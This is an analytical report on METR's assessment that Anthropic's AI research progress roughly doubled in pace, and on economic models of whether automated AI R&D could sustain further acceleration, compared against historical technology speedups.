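For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR's description of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

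METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. At 1.9x, a gap of 24 baseline months lasts 12.6 calendar months, or between 8.6 and 16 months across the confidence interval.

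An interval of this kind reflects scatter in the scores, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. This judgement also draws on evidence that isn't public. METR's team still disagreed about some of it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

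Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks). According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

### Why training compute isn't the explanation

Anthropic trains its models with far more computing power than it used to, but METR could rule this out as the cause of the steeper slope. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier slope. If compute keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it keeps adding roughly the same number of points to the index. To make the slope steeper, compute has to grow by a larger percentage than before.

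The change would have to be very large to explain the whole acceleration. If training compute supplied half of the earlier progress and everything else continued at its old pace, compute's contribution would have to become 2.8 times as large, because the average of 2.8 and 1 is 1.9. If the company had been increasing its training compute by, for illustration, fourfold a year, it would now have to increase it almost fifty-fold a year. A change anywhere near that size would stand out in the records that METR examined.

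The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest so far. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the calculation allows for such a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding, because a company can increase its total training compute steadily and still put an unusually large share of it into one model.

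Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the latest year. On Ord's reading, about 14 of the 19 points come from faster steady progress and 5 from the jump. The index would then rise by about 14 points the next year rather than 19, unless the company made another jump.

Later models can help to settle this, because scores would run parallel to the old trend at a higher level after a single jump, but would move further above it with every model if progress has lastingly sped up. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. Even if they do, they are still consistent with Ord's reading, which combines a jump with a smaller lasting acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in.

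### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR reached its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration partly by elimination. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of these would have sustained it for a year. The timing also fits AI as the main cause, since according to Rodriguez the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

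The timing of the acceleration is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it looks, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR believes that AI's share has grown, and AI could have become the main cause later, but in that case the starting date would be little evidence of its contribution.

The interviews suggest how AI could be speeding up research while people remain in charge. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because staff could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Without Claude, nobody would have tested most of those ideas, so this is different from doing the same work in less time.

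In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate.

If Claude did 26% of the work and people spent no time on that part, they could finish the whole only about 1.35 times as fast, because they would still have to do the other 74%. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce that gain. So if AI explains most of a twofold acceleration, it must mainly be helping people with work that they still lead. This agrees with what staff told METR.

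In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is plausible because the automated share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But Claude probably took over the easiest work first, so the remaining tasks could take much longer to automate.

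### Ways the figure could be wrong

METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that in almost every version, progress was around twice its earlier pace. But the lowest result was 1.1x, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

When the calculation includes other companies' models, the result falls to 1.4x, the same number that Ord reaches by an unrelated method. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, in which case part of its speed came from closing the gap and should fade. Or its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look worse than it was. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

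Anthropic's progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimated acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than METR measured, the estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.5x.

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program or another AI can grade. Developers can train a model on such tasks repeatedly, so its scores may rise faster than its usefulness in research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was any good. Scores can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't sped up much even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. An index can make both errors at once, exaggerating progress in programming while missing progress in mathematics.

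Most of the best evidence is secret, which makes these questions hard to settle. METR found that the redacted evidence made a doubling more credible, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The redacted pages therefore probably don't contain decisive proof. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster. If he is right, publishing enough for the public to check the figure fully would make AI development somewhat less safe. A second group of reviewers with the same access could still check it privately.

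### Why staff reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff reported the 12-fold labour uplift in informal polls. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that uplift, according to The Indian Express.

METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly chose which programming tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It doesn't show that AI slows Anthropic's staff down, because both the models and people's skill in using them have improved a great deal since.

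People also answer the question in different ways. Someone who uses AI to build ten charts in an hour may report a tenfold gain, although without AI they would have made only the one chart they needed. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about the value of AI in three ways and also asked how much people would have to be paid to give up their AI tools. Answers to the payment question reflect the value of the extra work as well as its quantity.

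Researchers outside the company have made much lower estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an estimate that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made staff four times as productive. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. It adds that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

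METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) uses code output rather than opinions to estimate how much AI increases the value of a researcher's work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person as they had earlier. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps only with the code. If coding and other work matter equally, that value is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

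The value of the researchers' work rises by nearly the same amount however well extra code can replace other work. If extra code were of little use without more thinking and experiments, researchers would have moved time out of coding. By Kwa's calculation, their code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would free a great deal of time for the rest of their work. If extra code replaced other work easily, they would have moved most of their time into coding, so part of the eightfold increase would come from longer hours spent coding.

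The calculation depends far more on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they used AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research value falls to 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little use, which would reduce the gain to 1.6-fold.

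Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. In the next quarter, output per person rose to 5.8 times the old level. He estimates the gain at around 2.5 times, but notes that others at METR disagree.

The gap between these estimates looks smaller after converting them to overall progress. The last column uses the square-root rule and assumes that software supplies half of progress:

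| Estimate | Labour uplift | Overall pace this would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, for Mythos Preview | 1.55x | 1.1x |
| Kwa, from code output before corrections | 2.8x | 1.3x |
| Staff using Mythos Preview | 4x | 1.5x |
| Staff using Mythos 5 | 6x | 1.7x |
| Staff using the newest internal model | 12x | 2.2x |
| Needed for an overall pace of 5x | 81x | 5x |

The lower estimates are for earlier models, so they may not contradict METR's figure for October. But if staff using the newest model also overestimate their gains several-fold, AI-assisted labour alone would produce noticeably less than 2x under this rule. Then either other causes contributed more than METR thinks, or faster labour speeds up research more than the rule implies, and the data in the table aren't enough to tell which.

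### What Anthropic reported, and how METR reviewed it

Anthropic's published estimates have risen during 2026. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, the company estimated that AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate in September's Opus 5.5 card was at least 1.5x. Later estimates were 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9x from METR.

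The last three figures rose from 1.5x to 1.9x within about six weeks largely because the evidence changed, so they don't show that progress sped up by that much in that time. The first was a minimum, and METR obtained the last by adding more models to the calculation.

METR has also reviewed two of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough. The first, from February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered almost uninformative, because it had few respondents and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated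 R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see.

Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

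"Less than 2" and "1.97" are consistent, but they give readers very different impressions of how close the company was to 2x. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

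When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Rodriguez reports that the company has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one, citing its current pace and the models it expects to build next. The statement matters because Anthropic had been the main party to claim a lower figure. However, it is partly a forecast and comes from the same internal data that METR used, so it is not a second independent measurement.

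### Other companies and public models

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The OpenAI data that Ramez Naam analysed describe what AI does at the company, not how quickly its models improve, so they include nothing directly comparable. The closest figure is the number of experiments per researcher, which rose 1.6-fold. If each experiment were as useful as before and nothing else changed, software progress would also be 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The true figure would be higher if the experiments were better chosen, or lower if they were trivial. OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 isn't evidence about the present pace.

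Outsiders can check public models, but these are a delayed and incomplete sample. Three of the models that matter most to METR's estimate finished training between July and October and had not been released by the time of the assessment. Relying on public scores could therefore mean missing several months of acceleration, which is a large part of the window if 24 months of progress at the baseline rate takes only a year.

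An industry-wide trend can also speed up when no single company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The frontier of a capabilities index can speed up for the same reason if the lead passes to a company that was already improving faster. METR avoids this problem in its main comparison by measuring Anthropic against its own past.

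In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If that continues, estimates of the pace will become less certain at a time when they matter more.

### How far 2x is from 5x

Nobody has measured an acceleration of overall progress close to fivefold. The highest pace METR mentions as plausible is 3x. Under the square-root rule, a 5x acceleration would need a labour uplift almost seven times what staff report with the newest model, and METR gives those reports little weight.

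METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times and it isn't confident. This finding doesn't show that a five-fold acceleration will happen, because a company can keep making progress for a year without reaching one. METR infers a significant risk that the acceleration will grow, but doesn't estimate by how much.

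The time to 5x depends on how the pace changed during the past year, and a single average can't show this. Here are three histories that all give an average of 1.9x between October 2025 and October 2026. In each, the pace continues to change in the same way afterwards:

| Pace after October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Time from then to 5x | Time from then to 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 1.9x and stays there | 1.9x | never | never |
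| Rises from 1x by the same amount each month | 2.8x | 15 months | 4 years |
| Rises from 1x by the same percentage each month | 3.2x | 4.5 months | 12 months |

The last history ends slightly above METR's plausible range for the current pace, but the data are too uncertain to exclude it. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks the acceleration may still be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. To tell these histories apart, researchers would need to measure the slope over shorter periods. But Anthropic finishes a new internal model only every month or two, so each short period contains few scores and its slope estimate is very uncertain.

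The delay is a problem for anyone who plans to act when the measured pace reaches 5x. If the pace rises from 1x to 5x by the same percentage each month, then when it reaches 5x, its average since the start is only 2.5x. An evaluator who fitted one slope to the whole period would report a pace not much higher than METR's present figure, even though 24 months of progress at the baseline pace would by then take less than five months.

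## Whether research returns and computing power can sustain acceleration

METR's figures suggest that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, but they can't show whether the pace will keep rising. Better AI does more of the research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find, and the future pace depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two with a standard equation, and much of the dispute about takeoff is over which numbers to put into it.

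### The research equation

Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 for technology in general. For AI, it gives the rate at which software S improves:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × L^a

Software's growth rate is L^a / S^b, where L is the amount of research labour and S is the level of software. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 0.5, four times the labour doubles the growth rate. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If b is 1 and labour stays fixed, each doubling of software halves the growth rate.

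Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(a−b). This rate rises as software improves if the return parameter r, which is a/b, is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

If b = 1, r = 1.3 and software doubled every eight months before AI helped, each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. Moving the software multiplier from 5x to 10x then takes 3.3 doublings. The first takes about a month and a half and each later one takes 19% less time than the one before, so all 3.3 take just under four months. If r = 0.7, each doubling slows the pace by 19%, and a software multiplier of 5x falls to 2.5x in under eight months and below 2x within a year.

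The effect on the time available for safety work is easier to see in overall progress. This table starts at an overall pace of 5x and uses the same values of b and the baseline doubling time. The assumptions are that training compute stays on its old trend and that software supplies half of baseline progress.

| r | Overall pace at the end | Time to make 24 baseline months of progress |
|---|---|---|
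| 0.7 | 2.1x | 7.9 months |
| 1 | 5x | 4.8 months |
| 1.3 | 15x | 2.9 months |

A safeguard that takes six months to build is ready in time only in the first row, and one that takes a year is late in all three.

Whether the pace rises depends on r, but how steeply depends on a − b, so forecasts with similar values of r can differ widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates for three fields of AI research and gets a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. That makes r about 1.4, and each doubling of software raises the pace by 31%. Starting from today's pace and leaving out any jump when AI takes over the research, the paper finds that progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. In the median case of Forethought's model, r starts at 1.2, but a is only 0.3 and b is 0.25, so each doubling raises the pace by less than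 4%. Going from a software multiplier of 5x to 10x takes 2.6 doublings of software with the paper's values and 20 with Forethought's, even if r never falls.

One reason to distrust the steeper version is that it sets a to 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. In the usual form of the equation, which Ord sets out, a is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering a to 1 while keeping r at 1.4 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

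Ord also points out that this models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since better software adds AI researchers but doesn't make them smarter, so he regards it as something of a lower bound. His own r is the exponent 1 + a − b, so it is above 1 in the same cases, but the values aren't comparable. The equation also ignores the time needed to train each new frontier model, which can be three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

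### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody has seen AI do all the research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did it. If software and labour both grow at steady rates, a times the growth rate of labour equals b times the growth rate of software, so r (a/b) is the growth rate of software divided by that of labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and the number of research staff at frontier companies doubles 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

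Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. Ho and Whitfill studied language models, computer vision and other areas in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improves in several domains with how fast research inputs grow.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Data |
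|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance |
| Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, adjusted for fixed chips and smarter AI |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several domains |

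Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1, so the data don't show whether the pace would rise or fall. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies an r of about 4, which is at the top of the highest range.

The inputs are also rough, because Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field. If important advances come from neighbouring fields where the number of researchers grows at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

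A more serious problem is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. Some advances help much more on large computers than on small ones, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect by retraining older models with and without certain innovations. According to Tadepalli, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is roughly 9% a year. Dividing only this remaining growth by the growth in research staff would give an r of about 0.1, and any acceleration would die out almost immediately.

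That is probably too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to ever-larger computers because their computers kept getting larger. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for other methods, but nobody knows how many it would find.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons to think that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, leaving out later improvements such as better use of tools. Smarter AI may also contribute more than a count of AI researchers would capture, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. But economists have mainly tested the equation on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, and it may not hold near the speed of an intelligence explosion.

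### Whether experiments have to grow

AI labour would probably not be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, while models in one test used around 500,000 tokens on a researcher's day of work. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Computing power for experiments would be scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

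The historical estimates of r come from years when labour and computing power grew together, so r is lower if the number of chips is fixed. If the two inputs count equally and only labour grows, each doubling of labour adds half a doubling of research effort, and an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7. Labour may count for even less. An input's share of spending is a guide to its importance, because a company that spends its budget well should spend most on the inputs that add most. In another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers r from 1.4 to below 0.5.

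Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The supply of experiments then grows as fast as the supply of AI labour, and r returns to 1.4.

This works only if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose researchers can trust a result only if it comes from a model nearly as large as the best ones. An efficiency improvement reduces the computing power a test needs, but it also lets the company build a more advanced frontier model with the same chips, and the next test has to match that model. The number of useful tests the company can run therefore never rises. So whether r is 1.4 or 0.7 could depend entirely on how large an experiment has to be.

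This is also why Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They tried to estimate whether researchers' labour and the computing power used for experiments are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, whereas if they are complements, researchers without chips are soon idle. Economists can estimate this from how companies respond to prices. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay and companies then buy far more computing power per researcher, the two look like substitutes.

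The same data can make labour and compute look like either substitutes or complements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. That is a strong response to the price, so labour and compute look like substitutes. But if frontier training runs also become 100 times larger, each researcher has enough compute for only the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs 10 times as much relative to pay. The number of experiments per researcher did not change despite the higher price, so labour and experiments look like strict complements.

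Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They don't know whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and they could get better at it. But an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, and Gundlach's results suggest that much of the past gain came from such ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Price data can't resolve the dispute because the answer depends on an assumption about experiments made before looking at the prices.

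### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

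Sustained acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace, much as in Amdahl's law. Capability gains let AI take on more tasks, but without better efficiency it has to divide the same chips among more of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

The 1.07 in the table is Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of its growth to better software. These figures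 give a return of 3.45, far above the threshold, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Anthropic's records suggest a lower capability return. At the pace Tadepalli assumes, the work that needs people would shrink by about 72% in six months. Anthropic reports that the part of its research that Claude does not lead shrank by only about a quarter between February and August 2026. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula gives a capability return of about 0.8, which is too low to sustain acceleration. This may well be an underestimate, because Claude can presumably do some tasks that staff don't yet let it lead. Still, it suggests that capability may be an obstacle too.

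When Tadepalli varies all his inputs at random, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

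The model behind the 49% figure leaves out experiment compute, the bottleneck that worries sceptics most. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, later acceleration comes mainly from AI with better research taste than any human, which the model counts only as a gain in efficiency.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI must add to research for acceleration to continue without more people or chips. Suppose a company triples the efficiency of its algorithms, which is worth about 7 points on Epoch's index. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort roughly triples. They estimate that effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year in recent history, so tripling effort should triple efficiency again, which is just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

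Their estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, which is a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. At 9% per point, every improvement leads to others a little over half as large. This feedback loop is much stronger than Naam's estimate implies, but it fades without more people or chips.

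They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood's guess of 1.55 gives less than 3% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so a given uplift for staff raises the total by less. If labour counts for half, the 9% becomes about 4%.

Other changes to the assumptions favor sustained acceleration. The 9% is an average, and the authors expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the latest 8 points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold depends on a 2024 estimate that efficiency in the first stage of training triples each year. A newer estimate, for the whole training process, is a tenfold increase each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% is enough.

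So "not yet strong enough" is the more likely reading, mainly because staff tend to overestimate their uplift, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calculation very loose and a first draft. It also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the newest internal model doubled the uplift that staff had with Mythos 5, and this applied to all research effort, the gain would pass the original threshold only if the newer model were less than about 5 points better than Mythos 5.

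Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If the code that runs on a company's chips already uses half of their capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. A spurt like that could take a company from 2x to 5x and then end.

Spending on research could sustain the acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, better AI raises output, which pays for more research. They measure how strongly each input speeds up the growth of the others and combine the results into a single number. Growth becomes explosive if that number is above 1, even when no single loop is strong enough on its own. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version, the strengths of the separate loops add up. If software supplied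 0.56, which is what a 9% gain per point implies, the loops through revenue, data and chips would have to supply only 0.44 to reach 1.

Those loops are probably too slow to matter if going from 5x to 10x takes only months, but they could help a company get from 2x to 5x over several years. A company with fast-rising revenue can also buy existing chips, which shortens its own delay without adding to the world's supply.

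### Experiments that could narrow the range

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence, because the existing data are less reliable than most people in the debate realise.

The most direct experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

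The survey would probably not be enough. The next table uses the formula with ρ from earlier, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, to show how much faster research goes with more labour:

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 (equal-powers rule) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41x | 1.40x | 1.33x |
| 10 | 3.2x | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| 100 | 10x | 6x | 2x |
| No limit | No limit | 32x | 2x |

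No manager could tell a gain of 1.41x from one of 1.40x, even though the acceleration has a ceiling in one case and not in the other. The difference shows up only when labour increases by a large factor. A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it might be able to run a hundred times as many AI agents.

A trial would also have to test whether discoveries carry over to larger models. Teams could look for improvements using only small experiments, and the company could then try the best ones in much larger training runs. If most of the gains held up in the larger runs, experiments wouldn't need to grow with the largest models, and the higher values of r would be more believable.

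A company could measure the gain per index point by randomly assigning staff to an older or a newer model. Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, and a 15% difference in research output would be hard to detect. With models five points apart, research would have to go about twice as fast with the newer one to reach the threshold, and that difference would be much easier to detect.

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers without running new experiments, because they know how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running agents. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether agents now use much of the total or very little.

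The trials would be much more useful now than later, because with AI progress five times faster, a company would have moved on to far better models before a six-month trial ended.

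## What past accelerations and past forecasts show

The return parameter for AI research is too uncertain to settle whether a five-fold acceleration is likely. Another approach is to look at how often other technologies have sped up that much, and for how long.

### Jumps and changes of pace

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then searched for historical data. They chose cases without a formal procedure, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that the set is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The frequency of large jumps in the set is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average.

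The study measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so the jump is 95 years. A jump is "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

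That count is a poor guide to takeoff because the study records only jumps of more than ten years. A technology that runs at 5x for a year ends up four years ahead of its old trend, and at 10x it ends up nine years ahead, so the study could miss both. For example, it found no jump of more than ten years in the strength of chess programs, but in 2008 they were about four years ahead of an otherwise very smooth trend, the same lead that a year at 5x would have produced.

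Lasting changes of pace are more relevant. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 15 trends out of 38 with at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. Five of the accelerations were:

| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | Doubled in 104 years | Doubled in 43 years | 2.4 |
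| Air speed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Land speed record, with jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Brightest artificial light, from the 1940s | About 0.5% a year | 90% a year | About 130, by doubling time |

Only the record for the brightest light kept up a pace above 5x for decades. It grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The land speed record rose from about 400 to 600 mph between 1963 and 1965, but by less than 200 mph in the six decades since. The air speed record for jets has stood since 1976.

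DNA sequencing is a well-documented case of acceleration. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, halving roughly every 20 months. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. Four years later, the cost was under $8,000. It had halved about every five months, four times as fast as before, and about seven times as fast in the first year. Between 2011 and 2022 it halved about every 33 months, slower than before the switch.

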